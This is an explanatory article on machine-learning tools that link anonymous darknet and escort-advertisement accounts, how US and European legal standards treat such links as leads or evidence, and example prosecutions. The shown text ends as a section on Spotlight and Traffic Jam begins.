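# Machine-learning links between online accounts in police work: investigative lead or evidence?

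## What a lead is, and what it takes to prove a crime

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text from patterns in the writing. Literary scholars used it on disputed plays and unsigned essays long before computers made it quick. Computer scientists now apply it to darknet markets, which are online shops that people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Sellers of drugs and stolen data trade there under invented names. A seller's account is called a vendor, though one person or several may run it. When police close a market, or its owners run off with the money, the same people often open accounts elsewhere under new names. Machine-learning software can compare the advertisements and suggest a link, meaning that two accounts probably belong to the same person or group.

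People disagree about how much a link should count. Few prosecutions openly depend on one, so people argue by comparison with face recognition, cryptocurrency tracing and older forensic databases, where police and courts have had more time to work out an answer.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a police cybercrime unit is investigating NorthPier, a vendor of fake oxycodone pills. The analyst runs NorthPier's advertisements through the software, which compares them with thousands of others and puts BlueHarbour, an account on a market that closed last year, at the top of its list. Both accounts misspell the same word, put the currency sign after the price and use a nearly identical paragraph about refunds. NorthPier has left no other trace, but BlueHarbour once posted an e-mail address.

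The link is a lead, meaning information that investigators use to decide where to look next and that nobody offers as proof. The people who build the tools mostly agree. Saxena (2026), in the Maastricht University doctoral thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, presents links as a starting point for investigations and warns that errors can lead to wrongful accusations. The analyst can follow up the e-mail address but cannot have anyone arrested, if only because there is no name to put on the warrant.

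### From two accounts to one offence

Between the software's score and a conviction lie three separate inferences, and they fail in different ways.

One inference links two accounts. The score measures how similar their advertisements are, not whether the same person controls both accounts. A rival may have copied BlueHarbour's refund paragraph, or two vendors may have paid the same person to write their listings. The data researchers use to train and score such software can also blur this distinction. In the part of Saxena's work that covers escort advertisements, phone numbers stand in for vendors' identities, so "same author" there means only "same phone number", and people share phones.

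Linking an account to a person is a separate step, and more advertisements will not supply that link. Even a perfect link between two accounts only reduces two unknown sellers to one. To get a name, investigators need something from outside the text, such as the registration details behind the seller's e-mail address, a payment that reaches a bank, or a laptop with the vendor's account still logged in.

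The last step is from the person to the crime. Under US federal drug law, the prosecution must show that the accused knowingly distributed a controlled substance or possessed it intending to distribute it. An advertisement does not prove a sale, and a laboratory has to test the pills. Vendors also sell their accounts and take on partners, so whoever held the NorthPier password in March may not have held it in January, when the shipment in the indictment went out.

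The arithmetic is unforgiving while a case rests on all three. Write the chance that the whole story is true as

P(same author) × P(this person, given same author) × P(this offence, given both).

If each of the three factors is 0.9, their product is 0.729, which leaves more than a one in four chance that at least one step is wrong. The 0.9s are only illustrations, and nobody in a courtroom multiplies like this, but a case can be doubtful even when each of its three steps looks strong.

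The multiplication applies only as long as the case depends on the link. If agents find the passwords for both accounts on one man's laptop, the resemblance between the advertisements hardly matters, and the prosecutor can leave it out. This is the best argument for treating links as leads, because a wrong one wastes some hours but does not affect the later evidence. The argument holds only if the later evidence is corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the tool's output. It is easy to mistake other support for corroboration. For example, a second analyst who reads the same advertisements already knowing the score, and agrees that they look alike, does not provide independent support.

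### What each legal standard permits

US law has no threshold for following a lead. Police acting on a hunch may read public listings, make undercover purchases and compare notes with other forces. Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to make a company hand over records, and they need only a reasonable possibility that the records will be relevant. That is enough to ask BlueHarbour's e-mail provider who registered the address. Suppose it was a man in Ohio.

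Reasonable suspicion is the next step up. An officer has it when specific facts, not just a feeling, point to criminal activity. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), it has allowed officers to stop someone briefly for questioning, and to pat the person down if they also suspect a weapon. It attaches to a person or a thing. Officers cannot stop an online account, so the more useful power in this kind of case is that postal inspectors may briefly hold a suspicious parcel while they look into it. A similar test applies to some online records. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a judge can order a provider to hand over login histories when investigators set out specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an investigation.

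Probable cause is the level of justification that the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a search warrant. A search requires a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place, and an arrest requires facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that the person committed an offence. With probable cause, agents can get warrants to search the man's house, his devices and the contents of his mailbox. A grand jury also needs probable cause to indict. The Supreme Court has declined to express the standard as a percentage, and judges have had few chances to say how much an account link contributes to it. If the agents watch the man from Ohio post parcels, hold one, and find that a drug-detection dog reacts to it, they can probably get a warrant without mentioning the software.

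Admissibility concerns whether a judge will let the jury consider a particular item at all, which is a separate question from how much proof is required. For software output, the judge asks whether the method is reliable. The usual rules of evidence do not apply to warrant applications or grand jury proceedings, so a link may help justify a search and still never reach the trial jury.

A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of the offence, but each piece of evidence need not meet that standard on its own. A juror who finds the resemblance between NorthPier and BlueHarbour only fairly persuasive may still properly convict on the evidence as a whole. Whether a link is used as a lead or as evidence therefore matters, because a link far too weak to prove a case could still, if a judge admitted it, make the difference to a verdict when combined with other evidence.

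At sentencing in US federal courts, judges need only find most relevant facts, often including the quantity of drugs, more likely than not to be true, and the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply there either. If the parcels prove what the man sold as BlueHarbour, but only the link ties him to NorthPier's much larger sales, the link might lengthen his sentence for the BlueHarbour sales even if it could not have been enough to convict him of the NorthPier ones.

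England sets a lower standard than the United States for the early steps and about the same standard for conviction. A constable may arrest without a warrant on reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence, a looser test than probable cause, provided the arrest is necessary. Prosecutors need a realistic prospect of conviction before they charge, and jurors must be sure. In the European Union, each member state has its own code. German prosecutors can open a case on an initial suspicion, but detention before trial requires a strong one. German judges are free to weigh evidence that an American judge might keep from the jury. A 2016 EU directive on police data comes close to a lead-only rule. It forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless national law authorises them with safeguards, including the possibility of human intervention.

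### DNA, ballistics and family trees

Investigators have treated forensic database matches as leads rather than proof for decades, so the similar warning that comes with account-linking software is not new. Each type of forensic database has one name for the database result and another for the result presented in court.

DNA is the most familiar example. The FBI's Combined DNA Index System, or CODIS, compares DNA profiles from crime scenes with one another and with those of known offenders, and laboratories call a match between two profiles a hit. When a hit identifies an offender, police normally use it as probable cause to take a new biological sample from that person to confirm the match, according to the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS)*. Laboratories may run an earlier check as well. Under one crime laboratory's internal rules, the *Procedure for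 CODIS Hits* (2021), staff mark the hit "Hit Confirmation Pending", then retrieve the stored database sample and test it again. Retesting the stored sample exposes an error in the original analysis, while a fresh sample also exposes a tube with the wrong name on it. The FBI's *NDIS Operational Procedures Manual* (2019), which covers the national level of the system, likewise treats a "candidate match" and a confirmed one as separate stages.

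Links between accounts call for the same caution as DNA database matches, but investigators cannot confirm them the same way. A fresh sample settles whether a DNA match is right because a person's DNA stays the same. Investigators cannot get an equivalent writing sample from BlueHarbour. They might compare the advertisements with a suspect's text messages, but people write differently in personal messages than in drug advertisements. The DNA database also has firmer legal ground. Federal courts have generally upheld the laws behind DNA identification against constitutional challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service.

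A lesser-known kind of DNA database hit more closely resembles a link between online accounts. When DNA profiles from two crime scenes match each other but don't match any known offender, police learn that one unknown person was probably at both scenes, which connects the cases but doesn't give them anyone to arrest.

Ballistics databases produce almost nothing but leads. A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it ejects, and the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), run by the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), stores images of those marks. Software compares a new image with the stored ones and lists possible matches. A trained technician reviews the list on screen, and any match that passes this review is a NIBIN lead, which ATF's *Fact Sheet* defines as "an unconfirmed, potential association". A firearms examiner compares the actual cartridge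 cases under a microscope only when somebody needs confirmation for court or another purpose. If the examiner agrees that they match, the lead becomes a hit.

The distinction between a lead and a hit is current policy. ATF updated the fact sheet in June 2026, and under its *MROS for NIBIN Sites* (2026), the standards that participating sites have to meet, a hit is "suitable for court purposes" after separate, independent reviews of the images and a microscopic confirmation. The network produced 193,269 leads in the 2025 fiscal year, about 15 percent of all the leads in its 28-year history. But the fact sheet doesn't give the number of hits, so a reader cannot tell how many leads an examiner checked or how many of those failed. Since confirmation can wait until a case needs it, detectives may spend weeks acting on a connection that no examiner has checked. Detectives acting on an account link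 would be in the same position, except that cartridge cases are still in the evidence room and can be examined later.

The third precedent, forensic genetic genealogy, is the newest and least settled. Investigators compare a crime-scene DNA profile with those in a database that members of the public use to find relatives. As the Federal Judicial Center points out, they do not need an exact match. They can start from a distant cousin and work through the family tree until they reach someone whose age and location fit the crime. In 2019 the Department of Justice announced an interim policy on genetic genealogy, which it described as a way to generate leads. The policy generally limits use of the technique to violent crimes and unidentified remains, after a CODIS search has failed. Agents may not arrest a suspect on the genetic association alone. They must first compare the suspect's own DNA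 with the crime-scene sample by the ordinary method.

Engadget (2019) reported that a final policy was due in 2020, but it seems never to have been issued. The *Carla Walker Act* (2026), a bill that passed the U.S. Senate on 10 June 2026, still refers in its definitions to the interim policy of 1 November 2019 "or any successor policy". The interim policy therefore appears to remain in force, nearly seven years on, for the department and those it funds. There is little regulation beyond that. The Policing Project's *New Reports Call for Urgent Guardrails on Emerging DNA Technologies* (2026) counts more than 1,000 US cases solved with the technique and two states with comprehensive laws on it. The project, based at New York University's law school, consulted prosecutors, public defenders, police officials and genealogists, and found near-unanimous support for confirming an identification by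 ordinary DNA analysis before any arrest.

The Senate's version of the *Carla Walker Act* would make the lead-only rule law, but only for police forces that accept its grants. Those forces could not arrest anyone solely on a genetic association, and they could turn to genealogy only after a CODIS search produced no "probative and confirmed DNA match". The Attorney General would have to turn these limits into regulations within a year of enactment. Grant recipients would also have to report how many of their cases produced a lead but no identification, the kind of figure that ATF's fact sheet omits for ballistics.

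## How software links online accounts to one author or seller

DNA laboratories know in advance which places on the genome to compare, but no such list exists for writing. People write differently about different products, and a habit that looks personal may be common to everyone who sells pills online. Developers of account-linking software therefore gather thousands of advertisements whose sellers they believe they know and train a program to tell the sellers apart. What the program counts as similar depends on those examples and on how the developers decided which advertisements had the same seller.

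Researchers give such programs two tasks, identification and verification. Identification means choosing the author of a text from a fixed list of known authors, such as finding which of last year's vendors wrote a new advertisement. Verification means judging whether two texts share an author, including authors who were not in the program's training data. Deciding whether NorthPier and BlueHarbour are the same seller is verification, and the training data may include neither account.

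These terms can confuse readers of the original papers. Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) call the fixed-list task verification and the open one identification in *VendorLink*. Saxena swapped the two names in the 2026 thesis, which follows the more common usage and is the better guide.

### From advertisements to a score

VendorLink uses public archives of seven darknet markets: Alphabay, Dreams, Silk Road, Traderoute, Agora, Valhalla and Berlusconi. Saxena and colleagues trained their main program on the first three, which together hold 272,696 advertisements from 3,896 vendors. They set aside the other four to test how well the method would adapt to unfamiliar markets.

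They first checked whether they needed machine learning. Older methods compare two texts by counting the keystrokes it takes to turn one into the other, the words they share, or the passages they have in common. They averaged three such measures and found that most advertisements by the same vendor had a similarity below 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left one vendor, cyanspore, out of the rest of the work because it had posted identical advertisements on different markets, which the older methods catch easily.

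For training, they joined each advertisement's title and description into one text, removed exact duplicates and otherwise left the wording alone. Tidying the text would have removed the habits they were looking for, such as CaliforniaDreams420 shortening "medicines" to "medi...", SAPIOWAX breaking lines with rows of hyphens, and QualityKing writing only in capitals.

Each advertisement also needs a label giving the right answer, which here is the vendor's account name. The researchers converted all names to lower case, so AgentQ and agentq count as one vendor, and they also treated a name that appears on two markets as one vendor. They had no ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who controls an account. Anyone can register a famous seller's name on a new market, and if someone did, the program learned from a wrong label.

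The program is a classifier that reads an advertisement and picks a vendor's name from a list. Saxena and colleagues built it on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a passage of text into vectors, long lists of numbers that reflect the words and how they combine. During training, the classifier predicts a name for each advertisement, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right name more likely next time. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the advertisements and held back a fifth for the final test. A version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters did better than one that does not. Saxena's team grouped vendors with fewer than 20 advertisements into a single class called "others", because experiments with different minimums showed that the classifier needed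 about that many examples from each seller.

A classifier like this can only output a name from its list, so it cannot identify a vendor who is not on the list, such as one who opened an account last week. For verification, the researchers therefore ignored its final output and used the intermediate numbers it computes. BERT processes text in twelve layers. The researchers compared the layers before and after training, found that the last four had changed most, and combined the output of those four into one vector for each advertisement.

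They call this a style vector, but the training doesn't confine it to style. Training rewards the classifier for using any clue that helps identify the right vendor, including the drug, the price and the country the parcels leave from. Two unrelated vendors who ship the same pills from the same country will have somewhat similar vectors for that reason alone. Saxena and colleagues accept that such vectors can pick up content and leave the remedy to later work.

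To compare two advertisements, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software's vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

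Comparing whole accounts is harder, because a vendor who sells many kinds of goods writes many kinds of advertisement. Such a vendor would score poorly even against an alias, meaning a second account name used by the same vendor. Saxena and colleagues adjust for this by dividing by how much each account's advertisements resemble one another:

normalised similarity = 2 × sim(A, B) / (sim(A, A) + sim(B, B))

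Suppose NorthPier's advertisements have a similarity of 0.60 to BlueHarbour's. NorthPier's advertisements have a similarity of 0.70 to one another, and BlueHarbour's 0.80. The normalised similarity is 2 × 0.60 / (0.70 + 0.80) = 0.80. A third account, GreyGull, sells one product and posts nearly the same text every time, so its similarity to itself is 0.98. Its similarity to NorthPier is 0.64, higher than BlueHarbour's, but its normalised similarity is only 2 × 0.64 / (0.70 + 0.98) = 0.76, so it ranks second to BlueHarbour.

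A score of 0.80 means that the two accounts resemble each other 80 percent as much as, on average, each resembles itself. The formula can also give a weak resemblance a high score. If each account has a similarity of only 0.30 to itself, a similarity of 0.27 between them gives a score of 0.90. An analyst who sees only the score cannot tell this case from one in which all the advertisements are very similar.

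Saxena and colleagues counted pairs of accounts scoring 0.8 or more as potential aliases and found 71 of them in the three main markets. Some pairs have obviously similar names, such as houseofdank and houseofdank2.0, which scored 0.98. Others, such as fence and tinsel, have dissimilar names but very similar advertisements, so an investigator searching for similar names would miss the link.

More often, accounts with similar names had low similarity scores. Only about 24 percent of these pairs scored 0.7 or above, and aussieimportpills and aussieimportpillsv2 scored −0.26. Saxena and colleagues suspect copycats, which is plausible because a copycat could benefit from a well-reviewed name. But a seller who hired someone new to write the listings would produce the same pattern.

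The training is also a reason to be wary of low scores, because it teaches the classifier to separate accounts even when one person runs both. If one person ran both fence and tinsel, training still pushed the accounts' vectors apart, because they had different labels and confusing them counted as an error. The vectors ended up close together anyway, which counts in favour of the link. Another seller's two accounts may have ended up far apart only because the classifier had learned to separate them, so a low score is weak evidence that two sellers are involved.

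Markets open and close, and few police units have as much computing power as a research group. For Valhalla and Berlusconi, which have 3,612 advertisements in total, Saxena and colleagues fed BERT's vectors into a much smaller network. It trained in under three hours on a laptop graphics chip with two gigabytes of memory and did about as well as a full BERT model. On the much larger Traderoute and Agora collection, it did worse than the full model.

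### When the only label is a telephone number

Investigators took an interest in Backpage, a US classified-advertising site that the authorities shut down in 2018, because traffickers advertised victims there among many other people's advertisements. Unlike darknet vendors' listings, the site's escort advertisements had no account names, so Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *IDTraffickers*, used telephone numbers as labels instead.

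The researchers started with 513,705 advertisements from 41 US cities, posted between December 2015 and April 2016. Advertisers disguise their phone numbers by writing digits as words, using the letter O for zero, or putting an emoji in the middle, so that automated filters miss them. To find the numbers, the researchers first ran a program that applies fixed rules, and then a neural network trained on artificially disguised numbers. They found numbers in only 202,439 of the advertisements.

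Next they joined the numbers into groups. Two numbers belong to the same group if they appear in the same advertisement or are connected through a chain of advertisements that share numbers. All advertisements in a group get the same vendor label. For example, if one advertisement lists number X, another lists X and Y, and a third lists only Y, all three get the same label, although the first and third have no number in common. After dropping vendors with fewer than five advertisements, they had 87,595 advertisements and 5,244 vendors.

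Grouping by shared phone numbers is a sensible way to make vendor labels, but a single shared phone or misread digit can merge whole groups that belong to different vendors. A seller who changes phones and never lists the old and new numbers together will also be labeled as two vendors.

The telephone numbers used to label the data must be removed from the model's input, or it could use them to get the answer. Saxena and colleagues masked these numbers, along with e-mail addresses, ages, dates and links, mainly to protect privacy. They also tried to mask names and places, but gave up because the available tools made so many mistakes. A model trained on this data can therefore use a working name or a neighbourhood as a clue.

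The IDTraffickers method also replaced VendorLink's slow comparisons with a search. The main VendorLink collection contains about 37 billion pairs of advertisements to compare. The IDTraffickers software instead computes a vector for each advertisement in the database and stores the vectors in an index. When the analyst submits a new advertisement, the software finds the stored vectors closest to its vector by cosine similarity and returns the corresponding advertisements, nearest first. The best-performing model, DeCLUTR, had already learned from general text to give similar vectors to passages from the same document before the researchers trained it further on the advertisements.

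*MATCHED* (Saxena, Ashpole and colleagues, 2025) adds images to the text. Its dataset has 28,513 Backpage advertisements from seven cities, with 55,115 images and about 3,550 vendors, again labelled by telephone number. One network converts the text into a vector, another converts the image, and the system averages the two vectors.

VendorLink trained its classifier to name vendors, and the classifier's usefulness for comparing accounts was a by-product. MATCHED gave its best model a second training goal, which was to pull the vectors of one vendor's advertisements together and push those of different vendors apart. It trained the model on advertisements from the southern United States and tested it on other regions. Because many vendors advertised in several regions, MATCHED also tested the model on vendors that appeared only in the new regions, and it did about as well on them.

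The image network works differently from face recognition. The same hotel room, the same pose, or a watermark in the same corner can connect one vendor's pictures. Faces are a poor way to link them, because only a little over half the pictures show a face and one vendor may advertise several people. Saxena and colleagues tried several face recognition models, which performed badly. Text vectors still retrieved the right advertisements most reliably, so Saxena used only those in the thesis's sample display for investigators.

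### Photographs and payments

Darknet sellers also photograph their goods, often with a handwritten name beside them to show that the stock is theirs. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *You Are Your Photographs*, trained a neural network to recognise sellers by the way they take pictures. To test it without knowing who ran which account, they split one vendor's photographs into two sets, treated them as two accounts and checked whether the network matched them. The correct match is known in this test, but it is easier to find than a real second account might be, since a vendor trying to hide one may use a different table and camera.

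Software can also link payments. Bitcoin records every transaction on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger shows addresses, strings of characters that can receive coins, and a user can create any number of them. Blockchain clustering groups addresses that probably have the same owner.

The main rule groups cryptocurrency addresses that fund the same payment. Suppose a buyer pays 5 coins, taking 3 from address A and 2 from address B. The payment must be signed with the private key for each address, so the rule is based on the assumption that one owner holds both keys. If B and address C later fund another payment, the software adds C to the group. IDTraffickers chains telephone numbers in the same way, and both methods can put strangers in one group. With cryptocurrency, this happens when people combine their payments in a single transaction for privacy, a practice called CoinJoin,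 and the software does not detect it.

Another rule uses the change from a payment to link addresses. A buyer who pays a seller 0.3 bitcoin from an address holding 1.0 normally has the remaining 0.7, less a fee, sent to a new address of their own. The software can add that new address to the buyer's group, but it has to guess which part of the payment is the change, using signs such as whether an address has been used before. A wrong guess puts the seller's address in the buyer's group.

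Neither rule gives anyone's name. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) attached names by doing business with exchanges, shops and other services and noting which addresses the services used. Once they knew that one address belonged to an exchange, they could label the whole group. Investigators can then ask the exchange who its customer was. Companies such as Chainalysis sell police forces software based on these ideas, and in 2024 a US federal judge let a jury hear evidence from such software.

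Blockchain links and writing links fail for different reasons. Two strangers may write alike by chance or because one copied the other. They will not sign with each other's private keys by chance, so clustering errors usually come from a wrong assumption about how people pay. An analyst who knows which rule connected two addresses can check it against the transaction, but no one can check the several hundred numbers in a style vector that way.

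### Language models as attribution tools

In the thesis, Saxena decided against using larger general-purpose models for advertisements with pictures because they needed too much computing power and had been optimised for other tasks, such as answering questions. At least for text, this reasoning quickly became outdated.

The simplest method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether one person wrote two texts. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, without training the models for the task. The models performed better when instructed to ignore the topic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings.

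*LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González et al., 2025) uses the models' word probabilities instead. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is. The method measures how much an example of one text's style helps the model predict the wording of another. If giving the model a BlueHarbour advertisement makes NorthPier's refund paragraph much easier to predict, the two texts may share an author. The method needs no labelled sellers, so it avoids the doubtful account names and telephone numbers that VendorLink and IDTraffickers depend on.

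The system in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) links accounts mostly by what people disclose about themselves rather than how they write. A language model extracts anything from an anonymous user's posts that might identify the person, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby. The software turns these details into vectors and searches another collection for the closest profiles. A language model then compares the best candidates with the anonymous user and predicts whether one of them is the same person.

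In one test, researchers took users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles led to a LinkedIn page, removed the obvious connections and had the system find the page again. In another, they split Reddit users' histories in two and had the system match the halves. The system worked far better than older methods, finding up to 68 percent of the true pairs with 90 percent of its answers correct.

LinkedIn pages have names on them, so a system that matches anonymous accounts to those pages can, unlike VendorLink, go from an account to a person in one run. An officer could easily mistake its answer for an identification. But its reasons are easier to check. If it links two accounts because both mention a broken ankle and a move to Leeds, an analyst can read the posts to see whether they do.

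It is unclear how well this method would work on drug sellers, since a careful seller writes about the drugs and reveals less personal detail than people do on Hacker News and Reddit. Style-based tools face a newer problem because many sellers can now have a chatbot write their listings, which removes much of what those tools measure. Saxena lists machine-written text among the factors that may limit how widely the methods apply.

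### What the analyst sees

The sample display in the thesis is a network diagram. The advertisement under investigation is a red dot, the ones that the software has retrieved surround it, and each connecting line carries a similarity score. An investigator can ask for everything that the software considers relevant or only the nearest five or ten, and in the examples Saxena leaves out anything that scores below 0.50. Other tools might show the same information as a list. For NorthPier it could look like this, with invented accounts and scores:

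| Rank | Account | Score | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BlueHarbour | 0.80 | misspelled word, refund paragraph |
| 2 | GreyGull | 0.76 | name of the pill, number in a pack |
| 3 | TinRoof | 0.41 | delivery times |

The highlighting comes from separate programs that estimate how much each word contributed to the model's answer. An analyst who sees it will naturally trust BlueHarbour more than GreyGull, which is reasonable because a shared misspelling is a better clue than the name of a popular drug. But when Saxena and colleagues ran two of these programs on the same VendorLink advertisement, the programs highlighted different words. One program also gave different results for two similar advertisements by the same vendor. The highlighted words are therefore a useful place to start reading, but they may not be what produced the score.

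A search for the nearest advertisements also ranks some account first even when the right one is not in the database. If NorthPier's seller had never traded before, another seller would still top the list unless every match fell below a cut-off. Cut-offs are a matter of choice and do not carry over from one tool to another. VendorLink's 0.8 applies to its normalised similarity between accounts, while the 0.50 in the thesis applies to individual advertisements, so the two figures cannot be compared.

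The 0.80 does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that the accounts belong to the same seller. These scores can be negative, like the −0.26 for the two aussieimportpills accounts, so they are not probabilities. Saxena and colleagues advise paying more attention to the order of the results than to the absolute numbers.

Turning a score into a probability would require testing the tool on pairs of accounts whose owners are known. That would give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the accounts have the same author than if they have different authors. Suppose that 90 percent of pairs with the same owner score 0.80 or more, and only 0.1 percent of pairs with different owners do. The likelihood ratio for a score of 0.80 or more is then 900. But if investigators search 4,000 accounts, exactly one of which belongs to the same seller, on average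 about four wrong accounts and 0.9 right ones will pass the cut-off. An account picked from those that pass therefore has less than a one in five chance of being the right one.

Those rates are hypothetical, and a real tool might do better or worse. Either way, the result would only be the chance that two accounts have the same author, not the chance that a particular person is guilty.

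## How investigators turn a link into a case

With BlueHarbour at the top of the list, the analyst can start looking for a name and for evidence of a crime. The steps below are in their intended order, though investigators often run several at once.

### From the advertisement to the laptop

Investigators first copy a market's public pages, including advertisements, while it is open, because listings disappear. When police shut a market down, they may also seize its servers, which hold records the public never saw, such as each vendor's sales and withdrawals.

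They then group the accounts, starting with identifiers unrelated to style. In trafficking investigations, Saxena and colleagues note, these are often phone numbers or e-mail addresses. On darknet markets, a vendor's PGP key serves the same purpose. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an encryption system that gives each user two keys. The vendor posts the public key, which buyers use to encrypt their names and addresses, and keeps secret the private key that decrypts them. Sellers who want to keep a good reputation use the same key from market to market, while those who want to disappear make a new one. A similarity score is most useful for tracing sellers who change keys.

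Undercover work is slow, so investigators must choose which vendors to pursue, and a link between accounts can change that choice. NorthPier may look like a small dealer with 40 reviews. If BlueHarbour had 2,000 and the same person runs both, NorthPier becomes a higher priority. If the link is false, the unit spends months on a minor dealer while a bigger one keeps selling.

Corroboration usually starts with an undercover purchase. Agents order pills from NorthPier, pay in bitcoin and send what arrives to a laboratory. That gives them proof of a sale, with a date and a postmark, though they still don't know who packed the pills. If the parcel was tracked, inspectors can use postal records to find where it entered the mail and look for similar ones posted nearby.

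The agents' payment also gives them a bitcoin address that the seller controls, or that a market controls on the seller's behalf. They try to follow the money to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually checks its customers' identities. A subpoena to the exchange, like the one to BlueHarbour's e-mail provider, may produce a name, a billing address or the internet address used to log in. Such records show who registered an account, but somebody else may have used it.

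A seized laptop or phone is the strongest evidence of who ran the vendor account. If the laptop holds NorthPier's password and private key, its owner will struggle to claim that someone else ran the account. If it also holds BlueHarbour's, it confirms the link between the two accounts, which the agents may not have tested while they built a sound case against NorthPier. A false link could still harm the man from Ohio, because agents would have gone through his records and followed him before they dropped him as a suspect.

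### The case against H00k3d

Albie Pagan of Utica, New York, sold prescription opioids and counterfeit banknotes under the name H00k3d. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (Franklin, 2021) describes how the FBI traced him.

Investigators linked H00k3d's accounts without machine learning. The vendor's profiles listed the markets where it had traded before, and several carried the same picture of a fish with a hook in it. Franklin, an FBI agent, also compared the public PGP keys on six markets, found them identical, and concluded that one individual had run the vendor for years. The keys don't quite prove that, because partners can share a private key and anyone can paste a copied public key into a new profile, although a copycat could not read orders encrypted with it. A shared key is still far stronger evidence of a link between accounts than a shared misspelling.

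Between January and December 2020, undercover investigators bought from H00k3d 13 times on two markets, Apollon and Dark Market. By the time of the affidavit, a laboratory had found hydrocodone in one order and oxycodone in another, and most of the other drug tests were pending. Nearly all the orders came in white Priority Mail envelopes with a $7.75 stamp, a printed label and no return address. Investigators used postal records to find many similar parcels posted in Utica.

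Investigators found Pagan's name by tracing H00k3d's withdrawals from an earlier market. Police had seized that market's server, and its records showed at least 222 withdrawals by H00k3d, five of which led to an account at a bitcoin exchange. The exchange supplied the account's e-mail address and login history, and one login, in November 2017, came from an internet connection registered to Pagan at a house in Utica. The same e-mail address had been used to open an account at a second exchange under the name Rodger Clempo. That exchange's identity checks pointed to a relative of Pagan's, which shows why a registered name is not enough to identify an account's user.

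On 15 September 2020, the day agents placed two of their orders, they watched Pagan leave home with a large white package and drop envelopes into twelve collection boxes. A postal inspector reached eight of the boxes before the mail was collected and found thirteen envelopes like those they had seen before. The next day, somebody mailed a parcel to the undercover buyer from the main Utica post office, and a postal worker took another envelope from a man driving Pagan's car. Inspectors got a warrant to open that envelope and found medication that H00k3d was advertising on Dark Market.

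A magistrate judge approved the complaint on 16 February 2021, and agents searched the house the next day. They found medication, packaging like that used for the undercover orders, $177,920 in genuine cash, and counterfeit notes. Pagan had apparently thrown away some of the counterfeits because they were not good enough to sell. In May, Pagan signed a statement of facts as part of a plea agreement and admitted using the name on nine markets.

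The links between accounts still affected the size of the case. Every undercover purchase took place on Apollon or Dark Market, but Pagan admitted to proceeds of $131,948 from reviewed sales on Dark Market and at least $1,011,079 on Wall Street, a market that had already closed. Because Pagan agreed to the figures, no judge had to decide whether a shared key and a shared name were enough to attribute the Wall Street sales to him.

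Franklin's affidavit does not mention account-linking software, but this is weak evidence about police practice in general. Agents do not have to put everything they know in an affidavit, and Franklin wrote that this one left facts out. The accounts were also easy to link because H00k3d wanted customers to know where it had traded, whereas NorthPier's seller may not want that.

### Writing style in charging papers

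Agents sometimes link accounts by their wording without using software. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (McCoy, 2023) describes a group of vendor names that included TrustedTraphouse, TrustableTraphouse and PopcornPlug. Some of the accounts shared a PGP key. Others had different keys but used the same introduction and signed off with "-TTH" or "-TT". Many also referred openly to one another, so the link did not depend on wording alone.

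McCoy, another FBI agent, did rely on software to trace the payments. A blockchain-analysis company had grouped 31 bitcoin addresses into one wallet, including an address that received money from an undercover purchase. The FBI followed transfers from that wallet to a second one, and from there to an exchange account in the name of Rick Schiffner, whose billing address was a house in Phoenix. Agents had already searched the rubbish from that house and found a notebook with Schiffner's name on it, adhesive notes labelled with the names of darknet markets and a list of sixteen orders. Postal data showed that postage for at least twelve of the customers was created on the date written at the top of the list. Each of these findings could have revealed an error in the clustering.

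Schiffner pleaded guilty in December 2022. McCoy alleged that at least two other people had worked on the accounts, and in a recorded call Schiffner complained that reviews had got worse since he let one of them take over "the market". Even a perfect authorship tool that linked every TrustedTraphouse listing might have led police to a business involving several people.

Agents used payment records and writing style to link Gal Vallerius, a Frenchman, to OxyMonster, the name under which he sold drugs. The Register's *Cops cuff 'dark web drug baron'* (2017) reported that 15 of the 17 payments out of OxyMonster's bitcoin tip jar went to an exchange account registered to Vallerius. Agents then compared his Twitter and Instagram posts with more than 1,000 comments by OxyMonster and found that both used double exclamation marks and repeatedly used the word "cheers".

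These similarities are weak evidence by themselves, because many people write "cheers" and the agents already had a name when they went looking for similarities. The laptop that Vallerius carried into the United States in August 2017 made the identification convincing. It held login details for Dream Market, about $500,000 in bitcoin and a PGP key labelled OxyMonster, according to IBTimes UK's *Alleged dark web drug kingpin arrested after flying to US*. Vallerius pleaded guilty in June 2018 to drug and money-laundering conspiracies, according to the DEA's *Dark Web Vendor Pleads Guilty to Narcotics Trafficking and Money Laundering Charges* (2018).

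### Spotlight and Traffic Jam

Police use of linking software is much better documented in sex-trafficking investigations. The two best-known products, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, collect escort advertisements and let officers search them and see connections between them.

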